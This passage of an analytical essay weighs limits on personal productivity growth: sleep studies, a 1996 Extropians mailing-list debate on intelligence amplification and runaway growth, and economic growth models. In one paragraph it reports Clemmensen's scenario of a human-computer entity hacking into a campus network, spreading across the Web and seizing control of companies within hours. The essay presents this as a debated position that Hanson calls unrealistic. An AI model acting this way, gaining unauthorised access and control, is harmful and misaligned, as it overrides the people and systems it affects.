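Advocates of polyphasic sleep can reply that these volunteers slept in one block, and that naps train the body to sleep more efficiently. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, Koa and Lo (2026) randomly assigned 40 young adults to either the six naps of the Uberman schedule or a single two-hour sleep. The nap group slept 22 minutes less in total, mainly because its members had to fall asleep six times, and they got less deep sleep. Both groups were sleepier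 and less vigilant than a well-rested group of 52 people from an earlier study.

The comparison between naps and a single sleep is less clear for performance. The nap group had slower typical reactions in the morning, but it had taken only three of its six naps by then, while the single-sleep group had just finished its full two hours. The groups did not differ significantly in processing speed. Because the restricted schedules lasted only 24 hours, Koa and Lo studied only beginners and could not test the claim that people adapt.

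The evidence for adaptation is thin. Rosenblum and Dresler (2026), in *Cheating hypnos*, describe their own earlier trial, in which ten highly motivated volunteers tried the Uberman schedule. Nine gave up within three weeks, citing its effects on their social life and well-being. The tenth lasted five weeks of a planned eight and showed surprisingly few cognitive impairments, so at least one person could think fairly normally on about two hours of sleep a day for more than a month. But his body almost completely stopped releasing growth hormone, a change that he would not have noticed and a vigilance test would not have detected.

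Rosenblum and Dresler also report that a 2021 panel of the US National Sleep Foundation found no evidence of benefits from polyphasic sleep and advised against it, citing concerns about physical and mental health and daytime functioning. But no study has yet been large enough to settle how the extreme schedules work over longer periods. In ocean races, where sailors cannot sleep through the night, several naps seem to preserve performance better than one short sleep. This supports napping as a way to make the best of too little sleep, but it does not show that people can need less sleep.

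They also argue that because a sleeping animal cannot watch for danger, natural selection would probably have favoured a body that could do the work of sleep in much less time. This argument is weaker for people with electric light. Our ancestors could do little in the dark, but a programmer who is alert enough can do as much at 3 a.m. as at noon.

### Limits on output per hour

Someone who believes that gains compound can accept almost all of this. It limits how many hours a person can usefully work, but does not yet limit how much a rested person can learn to do in each hour. A programmer who keeps doubling her output per hour can keep producing more without using polyphasic sleep to gain working time.

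Those who argue for a ceiling can answer that output per hour also depends on the body. If someone who reads 250 words a minute doubled her speed every five years, she would be reading 64,000 words a minute after 40 years, or more than a thousand a second. Attention is limited too. Musick could start a second job while a machine finished the first, but he couldn't read two contracts at once.

Memory could also impose a ceiling. If a person can learn only a fixed amount a year, the amount she loses each year grows with her knowledge until it equals the amount she learns. With Hamming's fifteen-year half-life, her knowledge levels off at about 22 years' worth of learning. This assumes that she learns no faster as she knows more, which people who believe in compounding deny.

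People can also get more value from reading without reading faster. A chemist who reads 250 words a minute, for example, can learn which papers to skip. Those who argue for a ceiling can reply that skipping bad papers is another way of recovering wasted time. If three-quarters of what she reads is useless to her, perfect selection would make her reading four times as useful, but she couldn't improve it further by skipping more.

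## The 1996 argument over people, computers and the economy

An unaided person can read and remember only so fast, so people who hope for runaway growth often turn to computers. In September 1996, two members of the Extropians list argued over how much difference computers would make. Dan Clemmensen, whose experience of complex systems came mostly from software, thought a person closely linked to a computer could set off runaway growth. Robin Hanson, then at Caltech and later an economics professor, thought even much better minds would only make the economy grow faster.

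### Joining people to computers

Vinge had already written in 1993 that he thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. An interface designer can add to a working mind without first having to work out what a mind is and build one, as an AI researcher must. Vinge suggested programs that would let human intuition guide a machine's search, and decision-support systems in which the user's guidance matters as much as the information the program provides.

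Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, reached a similar view. (He later lost the paper, but Damien Broderick reposted a saved copy to SL4 in 2002.) Clemmensen doubted that people could quickly improve themselves through genetic engineering, and he called it unproven that the brain has untapped potential that a better connection would release. He expected more from a division of labour in which the human set goals, recognised patterns and made decisions, while the computer stored, retrieved, calculated and displayed information. He thought the hardware could probably be as simple as a screen like a flight simulator's, a joystick and a microphone, but the software did not yet exist.

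He argued that once such a pair became modestly better at technical invention than the most inventive human, it could rewrite its own software and make full use of the internet's computers within a few hours. He called the resulting growth "hyper-exponential" and noted that it was not a true mathematical singularity.

### The posts of September 1996

The "Darwinian Extropy" thread was at first about space. On 10 September, Clemmensen and Hanson were debating whether a superintelligence would bother to leave its own star system. The same day, Anders Sandberg, another list member, predicted a gradual succession of better and better minds. Clemmensen thought it more likely that the first superintelligence would be something like "an experimenter together with a workstation and a bunch of software" and would augment itself rapidly. He did not expect it to be an AI without a human component.

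Hanson objected on 12 September that most complex systems, including people, companies and nations, can change themselves rapidly, but that useful rapid change is a lot harder. In his view, Clemmensen had given no reason to think it would be easier for his experimenter.

On 22 September, Clemmensen conceded that people and corporations could do little to augment themselves usefully. He made an exception for an entity with a substantial computer component, because it could understand and reprogram itself. Hanson asked a few hours later why it would understand itself any better than we do, and why understanding would lead to much improvement. Clemmensen answered that evening that we don't understand the basics of human cognition, so our attempts to augment ourselves have no firm foundation, but we do understand computers well enough to design better ones. A superintelligence could understand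 them too, so it could improve its own computer component, and he thought rapid feedback would follow.

So the list's defender of runaway growth did not claim that unaided people could achieve it, and on this point he was closer to those who believe in a limit.

Hanson replied the next morning with an analogy to the world economy. We understand its basics and can improve it, he wrote, but it does not explode, because good changes are hard to find and each usually makes only a minor improvement. To Hanson, Clemmensen seemed to imagine a long series of easy-to-find "big wins". Clemmensen accepted the description. He wrote that computing power doubled with every 18 months of development, and he based his expectation on the previous thirty years. He called computer firms that used their own machines to design the next generation "primitive precursors" of the entity he had in mind, though they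 were not yet focused or integrated enough for runaway growth.

Hanson replied late that night that the doublings would probably continue, but he doubted that their rate depended much on how clever the researchers were. If the rate were very sensitive to the number of researchers, he argued, firms would hire many more, and if it were sensitive to their IQ, firms would pay a higher premium for intelligence. He thought good ideas were plentiful and the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. How much of that work got done depended on the size of the world market for computers. He expected AIs and uploads (human minds copied into computers) to raise the growth rate, but not suddenly.

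Over the following days, Sandberg asked about the self-augmenting groups that Hanson said had done poorly, and Hanson (1996) named Engelbart's laboratory in *Self-Augmetatation Teams*. When another member called feedback on intelligence unprecedented, Hanson pointed to research as a precedent, since it feeds into education and makes people better at learning more.

Leitl accepted that precedent, but objected that each individual's intelligence had stayed virtually constant. In *What is Intelligence?*, the post that gave the thread its new name, Hanson (1996) suggested that being smart may consist mostly of knowing a lot and thinking fast. If so, minds that could alter their own hardware would get one big jump in speed, then diminishing returns as they used up the easy improvements.

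### Musick's claim to be accelerating

David Musick, whose advice on switching between tasks appeared on the list later that year, claimed more for unaided people than Clemmensen did. He wrote in *What is Intelligence?* (Musick, 1996) that he had become several times more intelligent over the previous few years by "rewriting" his mental software, and that his progress was still accelerating. This is the clearest personal claim of faster-than-exponential growth in the exchange.

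Suresh Naidu, another member, asked how he did it. Musick (1996), in *Incrreasing Intelligence*, described years of training his attention, inspired by the novel *Dune*. On walks he tried to notice the bark of every tree and the exact way a piece of litter tumbled in the wind. Later he watched his own thoughts as closely, which helped him catch errors sooner and follow up more of his stray ideas. He also staged arguments between imaginary people. He said that each gain made the next one easier, and that a day could now seem as long as several weeks once had.

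If "several times" means fourfold in three years, Musick was doubling his intelligence every 18 months, the same rate as the computers. Even without further acceleration, his intelligence would grow about 100 million times over a forty-year career. He offered no test scores or finished work as evidence. His methods may well have made him more observant and careful, but a person who trains himself to notice more will also notice more signs of his own progress. Naidu himself was sceptical. He expected that he could practise mathematics day and night, and improve, without ever matching the insights of the physicist Richard Feynman, whose mental hardware was better.

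In *What is Intelligence?*, Hanson (1996) agreed with Musick that better concepts make people smarter, and said he had only been paraphrasing the opposite view. But he applied the idea to the world economy, whose intelligence he thought came mainly from the number of people, the speed of their brains and what they know. He saw the cost of filling new brains with knowledge as the big limit on growth. A new researcher needs twenty years or more of education, whereas a copy of an upload would start with everything the original knew. Hanson expected this to raise the growth rate more than any increase in brain speed would.

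### The dispute narrows to rates

By October both men accepted that there was feedback. Hanson wrote on 3 October that all technological and economic growth involves feedback, and that it did even before the industrial revolution. He wanted a reason to expect a much faster rate this time. He had said earlier that computers were new, but that cars, trains and radio had been new too.

Clemmensen had replied on 2 October that only computers augment intelligence, and that the range of human intelligence is narrow. An entity as far above the average person as that person is above a chimpanzee could take over the world. The next day Clemmensen reduced his case to four steps:

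1. The computer contributes substantially to the entity's intelligence.
2. Computers are improving exponentially, and much faster than other technologies have.
3. A more intelligent entity can develop ways to augment intelligence faster than a less intelligent one.
4. The result is a fast feedback loop.

Even if every step is true, the loop need not produce runaway growth. The third step is that a smarter entity works faster, which leaves open how much faster it works and whether the next improvement is harder to find. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, an entity that gets only 50 per cent smarter each time will take longer to make each one.

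Hanson answered on 4 October that measures of computer cost and speed had improved at a roughly constant rate for four decades. Over that time the industry had doubled many times, and researchers had become more numerous and better informed and had far more computers. None of this had visibly changed the rate. He asked how much more intelligence or computing it would take before the rate visibly changed.

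Clemmensen replied that it would begin with the first true joint entity, in which the computer contributed directly to the entity's intelligence. Hanson said he had no idea what that meant if it excluded both existing computers and larger groups of people with better access to knowledge. On 9 October, Clemmensen explained that he did not think a large group was much more intelligent than its most intelligent member, partly because its members spend so much effort communicating. In his favourite scenario, a student fuelled by Jolt cola improves a decision-support program at two in the morning, then uses the new version to improve the program further. By four he is hacking into the campus network, by six he is running on the whole Web, and by the close of trading he controls a collection of companies.

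Hanson called this very unrealistic, because people already made decisions at high speed in war games and financial trading without causing fast economic growth, and half a century of computers had produced nothing like a take-off. Clemmensen answered that the internet had not yet reached critical mass, and that the missing element might be a particular piece of software. On 14 October Hanson dismissed this as wishful thinking, since machines had been joining the internet for a long time with no visible take-off. In May 1998 Clemmensen was still defending a "spike" started by one person or a few, against Sandberg's slower "swell".

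### Is understanding necessary, or enough?

Clemmensen's premise about people is too strong. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and people invented writing without knowing how memory works. A person can find a better way to study by trying several and keeping the one that works. She probably can't redesign her brain without understanding it, so she has to look for improvements within limits she can't change.

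Hanson also pointed out that understanding a system is not enough to improve it. An engineer may understand a petrol engine completely and still be unable to double its efficiency because of physical limits. Clemmensen had a fair reply, since computers had improved enormously while most other machines had not. That record makes computers a much better candidate for repeated improvement than the economy, but only experience can show how long the improvement will continue.

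On 22 September Clemmensen said that the joint entity could understand and reprogram itself. But one of its components is a person, and by his own premise nobody understands how people think. The entity could therefore reprogram the computer but not the person.

### What thirty years of doublings show

A doubling every 18 months for thirty years makes twenty doublings, or about a millionfold improvement. This is strong evidence that there were many improvements to find, but not that they were easy to find or stayed easy, because the industry was putting more and more work into the search.

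The record also counts against a runaway. Clemmensen himself said that engineers were already using computers to design computers. If that feedback were strong, the doubling time should have been getting shorter, but in his and Hanson's account it stayed about the same. Clemmensen could reply that the effect begins only past a threshold, with no sign of it beforehand. That is possible, but unless the threshold is specified, the claim is very hard to test, because every year without a take-off is compatible with it.

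Hanson's account also has a gap. In September he said that progress depends on the size of the market, because more sales pay for more researchers, who try more ideas. In October he said that the rate of progress did not seem especially sensitive to the size of the industry. The two claims are consistent if computers were getting harder to improve about as fast as the industry was growing, a possibility Hanson mentioned only in passing.

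If so, the number and ability of researchers matter a great deal, though the constant rate makes this hard to see. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes twice as much research as the one before, and the industry's research effort doubles every 18 months. Speed then also doubles every 18 months. Now suppose a new tool gives every researcher a one-time tenfold increase in productivity. The industry gains about 3.3 extra doublings, and then the old pace returns. Hanson predicted this kind of one-time jump.

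But if every doubling of computer speed also doubles what each researcher can do, and the industry keeps growing as before, the doubling time halves every 18 months, which produces Clemmensen's hyper-exponential growth. His conclusion therefore depends on whether computers take over a growing share of the research or only help with part of it. Neither man offered a measurement of this.

### What firms pay for talent

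In his hiring argument, Hanson uses the labour market to test whether more or cleverer researchers would bring better computers much sooner. If they would, employers, who want better computers, should be willing to pay for the researchers. But a firm pays only for the value it can keep. Suppose an extra researcher costs $100,000 a year and speeds up progress in a way that is worth $1 million to the world, but competitors soon copy her ideas, so her employer keeps only 5 per cent of that value. The firm would lose $50,000 a year by hiring her, even though her work is worth ten times her salary to the world.

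The argument also draws only on differences between human researchers. If ten good researchers can't replace one brilliant one, we can learn little about the effect of greater intelligence from the effect of hiring more people. As firms hired more researchers, they presumably had to become less selective, so the gain from having more researchers could have hidden a loss from their lower average ability.

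In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was complaining about a rival and had a reason to pick the most extreme offers, but even a tenth of that would be a large premium for talent. By the standard Hanson set in 1996, pay like this suggests that at least some firms now think their progress depends heavily on who does the research.

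High pay for researchers doesn't show that Hanson was wrong about where the main cost lies. Suppose a researcher helps decide how to spend $10 billion on computers and experiments. If her judgement makes that money go 1 per cent further, she is worth $100 million to her employer. Hanson had said that raw smarts help a little in picking the winners, and a little help is worth a lot when trying out ideas costs billions. His market-size argument would predict such high pay in a very large market.

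Such a premium also reflects more than IQ. A firm that hires a leading researcher gets her experience and her knowledge of what has failed elsewhere, and it takes her away from a competitor. That last benefit may be worth a lot to the firm without speeding up the field at all. High pay at one moment also doesn't show how fast her output per hour is growing.

### The slowest part of the team

On 9 October Finney asked what would happen if the whole economy grew as fast as computer performance, so that everyone became twice as rich every couple of years. Hanson replied that when there are several kinds of costs, the slowest to improve tends to determine the growth rate. Computers could determine the economy's growth rate only if they were the main cost of nearly everything, which he thought unlikely before uploads or AIs.

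The same reasoning applies to Clemmensen's student at his workstation. Suppose each round of improvement initially takes nine hours of computing and one hour for the student's decisions. An infinitely fast computer would cut the round from ten hours to one, a tenfold gain. If a game-like display then let him decide twice as fast, the round would take half an hour, and the total gain would be twentyfold. To speed up the round further, he would have to leave more and more of the decisions to the computer.

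Clemmensen leaves setting goals, recognising patterns and making decisions to the human because computers were worse at them. If computers learned to do all three, the runaway could continue without the student. Otherwise, his own speed would limit the pair, however powerful the computer became.

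## Whether a fixed day limits growth: the equations

How soon Clemmensen's student would start to hold back his computer depends on how everything else grows. People on the mailing lists seldom put their claims about growth into equations. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked the SL4 list for a model of recursive self-improvement in which simulated agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out agents that receive outside information on how to improve. This rule would exclude nearly all human learning, since people learn from teachers and books.

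Eight months later, in February 2009, Hines posted six small models to the same list. He expected people to call them simplistic and invited equally concrete countermodels, so that people arguing could say which model they meant.

Each model describes a single number, capability. For a person, it can stand for productivity, with the length of the working day held constant.

### Six models of capability

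Hines gave equations but no solutions or numbers. In the examples below, capability *c* starts at 1 and rises by 8 to 11 per cent in the first year, and *t* is time in years.

| Model | Gain per year | Solution | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1*t* | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Proportional gain | 0.1*c* | e^(0.1*t*) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
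| Inverse gain | 0.1 ÷ *c* | √(1 + 0.2*t*) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Effort plus self-improvement | 0.08 + 0.02*c* | 5e^(0.02*t*) − 4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Threshold at *c* = 3 | 0.1, plus 0.1*c* above 3 | 1 + 0.1*t* to year 20, then 4e^(0.1(*t* − 20)) − 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 28.6 |
| Fixed part | worked out below | worked out below | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

A constant gain gives linear growth, as when a pianist learns one new piece a month. Her percentage growth keeps falling, and in the table it drops from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent by year 40.

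Productivity grows exponentially if each round of improvement raises it by the same percentage. Suppose a programmer spends every Friday improving her tools, and each Friday makes her 0.2 per cent faster. After fifty Fridays she is about 10 per cent faster. But for her growth to stay exponential, a Friday in year 40 has to speed her up by the same percentage as a Friday in year one, when her tools were bad and improvements were easy to find.

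The inverse model describes someone who uses up the easy improvements. An editor might first correct her most common mistake, then progressively rarer ones. Capability grows as the square root of time, so it has no ceiling, but each doubling takes four times as long as the last. In the table, going from 1 to 2 takes 15 years and going from 2 to 4 takes another 60. Someone with a capability of 1 at age 20 would reach 4 at age 95.

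The fourth model adds a constant gain to a proportional one. Hines told it as a story about an engineer who works on a system until its improvements to itself exceed hers. For a person, the constant gain could come from a weekly lesson, and the proportional gain from her growing ability to notice and correct her own mistakes. In the example, the proportional gain overtakes the constant one after 23.5 years. Her growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year towards 2 per cent, then stays near 2 per cent indefinitely. So a falling growth rate does not by itself show that someone is approaching a ceiling.

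Hines thought most rhetoric about artificial general intelligence used the threshold model, in which self-improvement contributes nothing until capability passes a certain level. Clemmensen's claim that the internet had not yet reached critical mass has the same form. Learning to read may be a human example, since a child depends on her teacher's pace until she can read well enough to teach herself from books. In the table, the yearly gain jumps from 0.1 to 0.4 in year 20. If the threshold were 6 instead of 3, a person would need 50 years to reach it, and her gain would look constant for her whole career.

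### A system with a fixed part

In the last model, Hines measures capability as speed. Every piece of work passes through two parts, one that the system can modify and one that it can't. If the fixed part works at speed *n* and the modifiable part at speed *m*, each piece takes 1/*n* + 1/*m* units of time, and the speed of the whole system is

*c* = 1 ÷ (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

The system applies its total speed to improving the modifiable part:

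d*m*/d*t* = *p* × *c*

Here *p* is the improvement that each unit of capability brings. For example, a translator who needs an hour for each page might spend six minutes reading the original and 54 on everything else, such as looking up words and drafting. If she can't learn to read faster, *n* is 10 pages an hour, and *m* starts at 1.11.

To solve the model, put the first equation into the second:

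d*m*/d*t* = *p* × *n* × *m* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Moving everything that contains *m* to one side gives

(*n*/*m* + 1) d*m* = *p* × *n* d*t*

Integrating from a starting speed *m*₀ at time zero then gives

*n* × ln(*m*/*m*₀) + (*m* − *m*₀) = *p* × *n* × *t*

This yields the time at which the translator reaches any given speed. For *n* = 10 and *p* = 1:

| Total speed *c* | Speed of the modifiable part *m* | Time *t* | Share of her time in the fixed part |
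|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 8 | 40 | 7.5 | 80% |
| 9 | 90 | 13.3 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 990 | 106 | 99% |

Early on, the modifiable part takes up most of her time, so improving it speeds up nearly everything she does, including the next improvement. Growth is then close to exponential. But the first doubling takes 0.95 units of time, the second 1.4 and the third 5.1. A fourth would take her to 16 pages an hour, which is impossible because reading alone limits her to 10.

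Later, almost all of her time goes into reading. The modifiable part keeps gaining roughly *p* × *n* per unit of time. The remaining distance to the ceiling is *n*² ÷ (*n* + *m*), and halving it takes about twice as long each time. By *t* = 106 she does everything except reading 891 times as fast as she once did, but translates only 9.9 times as many pages. Her output has almost stopped rising, even though her methods still improve every year.

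If the unit of time is a decade, she reaches 5 pages an hour after 31 years and 9 after 133. The earlier table of all six models uses this version, which matches effort plus self-improvement to one decimal place after both 10 and 20 years. Even with twenty years of perfect records, we could barely distinguish this curve, which can never pass 10 pages an hour, from one that eventually grows exponentially.

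### Amdahl's law and a reply to it

Computer designers had met the same limit long before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was answering people who expected the next big advances to come from connecting many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data. This share had hardly changed in ten years, and processors apparently could not divide the housekeeping among themselves. A specialised machine might halve it, he thought, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that the overhead alone would limit such machines to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. (Half of 40 per cent is 20 per cent, and 1 ÷ 0.2 is 5. A third of it is about 13 per cent, which gives 7.5.)

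Amdahl's article contains no equations. The usual formula for his law appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. If a share *s* of the work has to run in sequence, *N* processors speed up the whole job by

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

This speedup stays below 1/*s* however many processors there are. The translator begins with a fixed share of one-tenth, so she can never become more than ten times as fast. Hines's fixed-part model is therefore Amdahl's law with an added rule for how quickly the rest of the work improves. That rule determines how long it takes to get near the limit.

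Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. Once the translator reaches 9 pages an hour, doubling the speed of everything except reading would raise her output by only 5 per cent, while doubling her reading speed would raise it by 82 per cent. This kind of ceiling holds only while the fixed part stays fixed. Amdahl observed that designers had overcome one obstacle after another, though none had been easy, since an easy one would not have remained an obstacle.

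Gustafson thought people were misusing the formula. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering and physics problems on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential share was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, so Amdahl's formula should have limited the speedup to between about 110 and 200. They reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

They got these figures by holding something different constant. Amdahl's formula assumes that people run the same problem on a bigger machine. In practice, Gustafson argued, they keep the running time about the same and take on a bigger problem, for instance by simulating a material on a finer grid. Tasks such as loading the program take no longer than before, so the extra processors all go into the part that grows. If *s* is now the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine, the speedup is

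*s* + (1 − *s*) × *N*

This has no upper limit.

A person's working day also has a fixed length, and someone who gets faster usually takes on more work instead of going home early. Suppose a worker spends two hours of her eight-hour day on e-mail, however much she finishes, and doubles her speed at everything else every five years. Her output then doubles every five years too, because e-mail always takes the same quarter of her day and doesn't limit how much she can finish in the rest.

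Now suppose each report she finishes brings ten minutes of e-mail. Then she can't finish more than 48 reports in eight hours, even if writing them takes no time. The earlier example of a worker who spends half her time on e-mail and meetings also assumes that these grow with her work. A fixed part caps output only if every additional piece of work requires some time on it.

However, an additional piece of work can be hard to define. By Gustafson's measure, a simulation that needs 1,000 times as much calculation counts as 1,000 times as much work. But an engineer's client may still see only one bridge design, and the finer simulation may not have improved it.

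### Lucas: learning in proportion to skill

None of Hines's models makes anyone give up working time to learn. The economist Robert Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), made this trade-off part of his theory of growth. He defined skill, *h*, by what it lets a person produce, so that one worker can replace two who each have half her skill. She spends a fraction *u* of her working time producing and the rest learning. Her output is proportional to *u* × *h*, and her skill grows according to

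d*h*/d*t* = *r* × *h* × (1 − *u*)

The constant *r* is the rate at which skill grows for someone who does nothing but learn. If she always divides her time in the same way, her skill and output both grow exponentially at the rate *r* × (1 − *u*), because a given percentage gain in skill takes the same amount of study at any level. A fixed day therefore doesn't prevent exponential growth, even if she never increases the share of the day that she spends learning.

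The growth may still be slow. When Lucas fitted one version of his model to US data, he estimated *r* at 5 per cent a year and the share of time spent producing at 82 per cent. Skill then grows by 0.9 per cent a year, so it doubles every 77 years and rises by 43 per cent over a forty-year career. An ambitious person may do much better than these economy-wide averages, but Hamming's rule requires about 17 per cent a year.

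At the same value of *r*, a worker who spends a fifth of her time learning needs almost 24 years to overtake the weekly output of an equally skilled colleague who spends a tenth. Anyone who expects to retire before then has less reason to spend the extra time learning.

Lucas acknowledged that people acquire skill rapidly when young, then more slowly, then not at all, which could mean that each percentage gain is harder than the last. But the same pattern would appear if learning stayed just as easy and people did less of it because they had fewer years left to use the results. He cited work by the economist Sherwin Rosen, who had found proportional growth compatible with the evidence on individual earnings. Individuals may therefore grow proportionally, but this evidence is only weak support because another explanation fits the same facts.

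Lucas also considered a version with diminishing returns:

d*h*/d*t* = *h*^*a* × *G*(1 − *u*)

*G* is a function that rises with the time spent learning, and *a*, the exponent on skill *h*, is less than 1. As *h* rises, its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, even if the person learns all day. With constant effort, *a* = 0 gives constant gains, and *a* = −1 gives the square-root growth of Hines's inverse model. Lucas rejected the version with *a* below 1 because he wanted a theory in which skill could keep an economy growing, and in that version it could not. His reason applies to modelling an economy and doesn't show that *a* is at least 1 for a person.

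### Ben-Porath: diminishing returns, decay and retirement

Two decades earlier, the economist Yoram Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, had modelled an individual with much less room to grow. She too has a fixed amount of time in each period, to divide between earning and learning. She acquires new skill at the rate

β₀ × (*s* × *h*)^β₁ × *D*^β₂

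Here *s* is the share of her time she spends learning, and *D* is what she buys to help her, "anything from tuition to vitamin pills". The exponents β₁ and β₂ add up to less than 1, so doubling both the skill she applies to learning and her purchases gives her less than twice as much new skill. Her existing skill decays at a constant percentage rate, and her working life ends on a known date.

She keeps learning until the next bit of skill would cost more than it would earn. The cost rises the more she tries to learn at once, and the benefit shrinks with age because she has less time left to use what she learns. If interest and decay together come to 10 per cent a year, a unit of skill gained forty years before she retires is worth 98 per cent of what it would be worth if she worked forever. With ten years left it is worth 63 per cent, and with one year left 10 per cent. So after she finishes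 full-time study, she learns a little less each year until she retires.

The model roughly reproduces the typical path of a person's earnings, which start at zero during full-time study, rise at a declining rate and eventually fall. Part of the rise comes from spending less time learning, so earnings exaggerate the growth of her abilities. Ben-Porath points out that someone at the peak of her earnings has already passed the peak of her productive capacity. Publication counts can likewise exaggerate a scientist's growth if she publishes more each year because she has stopped reading outside her field.

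A longer life would not by itself give this person exponential growth. If she never had to retire, Ben-Porath's equations imply that she would eventually add the same amount of skill every year. More skill lets her learn more in an hour, but it also raises the pay she gives up for that hour, and in the basic model these two effects cancel exactly. Her skill would then grow linearly if it didn't decay, but with decay it would level off, as memory did in the earlier example.

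Ben-Porath admitted that the cancellation was partly a matter of convenience. If a lawyer's fee rises from $100 an hour to $500 but she learns no faster, the same lesson costs her five times as much in lost fees, so she will study less. If skill raises her learning speed more than her fee, she may learn more each year for a while. Her earnings then curve upwards, much as believers in compounding would expect, before they flatten. Diminishing returns and approaching retirement eventually slow her down.

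Ben-Porath also worked out the case without purchased inputs, decay or diminishing returns. Skill then grows exponentially during full-time study, and the best plan is to study full-time until a certain date and work full-time afterwards. For someone who starts at 15 and retires at 75, with skill growing by 10 per cent a year during study and an interest rate of 5 per cent, the best plan is to study until 61 and then work for fourteen years at about 100 times her original productivity. She would have to borrow 46 years of living expenses, which the model allows. He noted that nothing we know of the real world supports this pattern of study and work.

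Even in this extreme case, her output doesn't grow exponentially, because it is zero for 46 years, then jumps to its maximum and stays there. For her output to grow exponentially along with her skill, she has to keep dividing her time between work and learning, perhaps because she needs an income.

### What produces a ceiling

A fixed day alone does not cap output, since output grows exponentially in Lucas's model, where the worker's day is fixed. Some of the other commonly proposed limits cap output only in combination. In the following examples, skill starts at 1 and learning initially adds skill at a rate of 15 per cent a year. "Diminishing returns" means that learning adds skill at a rate proportional to the square root of existing skill. In the examples with decay, skill decays at 5 per cent a year.

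| Assumptions | Productivity after 40 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional learning | 403 | Exponential growth |
| Proportional learning, decay | 55 | Slower exponential growth |
| Diminishing returns | 16 | Growth without limit, but slower than exponential |
| Diminishing returns, decay | 5.1 | Levels off at 9 |
| Proportional learning, decay, and a fixed part that takes a tenth of the original time per task | 8.6 | Levels off at 10 |

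If people learn faster than they forget, decay alone only lowers the growth rate. Diminishing returns alone make growth slower and slower but don't stop it, unless further practice eventually adds nothing, as is nearly the case for typing. Together, decay and diminishing returns produce a ceiling, because losses then grow faster than gains. A fixed part limits output on its own, even while the person's other skills keep growing exponentially.

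With the same number of hours in the day and the same first year of learning, one set of assumptions gives a result 80 times as large as another after forty years. Only studies of how people improve can help us choose between them.

### From one person to a family or a society

A person's skill stops growing when she dies, however fast it grew. Lucas wanted to describe an economy that keeps growing, so he applied his equation to a family that never dies out. He warned that adding its members' skills together is not enough to do this. If nobody passed on any skill, each generation would start from the beginning, and the family's total skill would stay constant as long as its size and mix of ages did.

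To make the equation hold for a family, he had to assume that each member's skill follows it and that each new member starts at a level proportional to what the older members have reached. Suppose everyone quadruples her skill during her life and children start at half their parents' final level. If the first generation goes from 1 to 4, the next goes from 2 to 8 and the one after that from 4 to 16. Skill doubles with each generation, although every child starts below her parents' final level. If children started at only a fifth of that level, skill would slowly decline from one generation to the next.

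Lucas concluded that acquiring skill is "a social activity", unlike accumulating machines. He assumed that individuals could learn exponentially, and turned to families to explain how their gains could outlast them.

He made a similar argument about products. Workers get better at making any one product quickly at first, then more slowly, then not at all. But if companies keep introducing new products, and experience with the old ones carries over, total skill can keep growing. A person's skill might also keep growing if she moved from one field to another and enough of it carried over. Hamming, however, expected people who changed fields to start again almost from nothing.

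Econ-ARK's lecture notes *The Lucas Growth Model* describe a stronger objection from the economist Gregory Mankiw. He distinguishes knowledge, which is in books and journals, from human capital, which is the part of that knowledge people have learned by studying. Because lives are finite, one person can learn only so much. Human capital therefore can't be the source of perpetual growth, although knowledge perhaps can. Econ-ARK adds that learning without limit or diminishing returns makes no sense for an individual.

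Mankiw's argument rules out endless growth in one person, but not forty years of exponential growth. If skill grows continuously at 5 per cent a year, after forty years it is about 7.4 times as high, which may be well below the most that a person can learn. The claim that an individual must face diminishing returns needs separate evidence, because it doesn't follow from the length of her life.

Lucas's central hypothesis in *Human Capital and Growth* (2015) was that people learn more when they deal with more productive people. He found that a model built on this hypothesis could account for all observed economic growth. If he is right, a beginner in a good laboratory has plenty of people to learn from, but the most productive person there would have to find better colleagues elsewhere or work out the next improvement herself.

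## How people's output grows over practice and careers

Two kinds of records help show which of these growth equations fits real people. Psychologists have timed people practising a single task, which comes close to measuring productivity, but only for narrow skills. Other researchers have counted the papers that scientists publish each year. These counts cover decades of varied work but don't account for the hours worked.

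### The law of practice

In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "power law of practice". They pointed to studies of tasks as different as making cigars and reading inverted text, in which people's times fell along much the same curve:

*T* = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *T* is the time that the *N*th repetition takes, *a* is the time for the first one, and *b* depends on how fast the person improves. If *b* is one-third, a cigar maker who needs ten minutes for her first cigar needs five for the eighth, two and a half for the 64th, and one and a quarter for the 512th.

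Her productivity has no ceiling under this formula, but each doubling takes eight times as much practice as the one before. If she makes the same number of cigars every year, she doubles her speed between the end of year 1 and the end of year 8, and doubles it again by the end of year 64. After forty years she works about 3.4 times as fast as she did after one. This growth corresponds to an exponent of −2 in Lucas's equation with diminishing returns, which is even less favourable than the −1 of Hines's inverse model.

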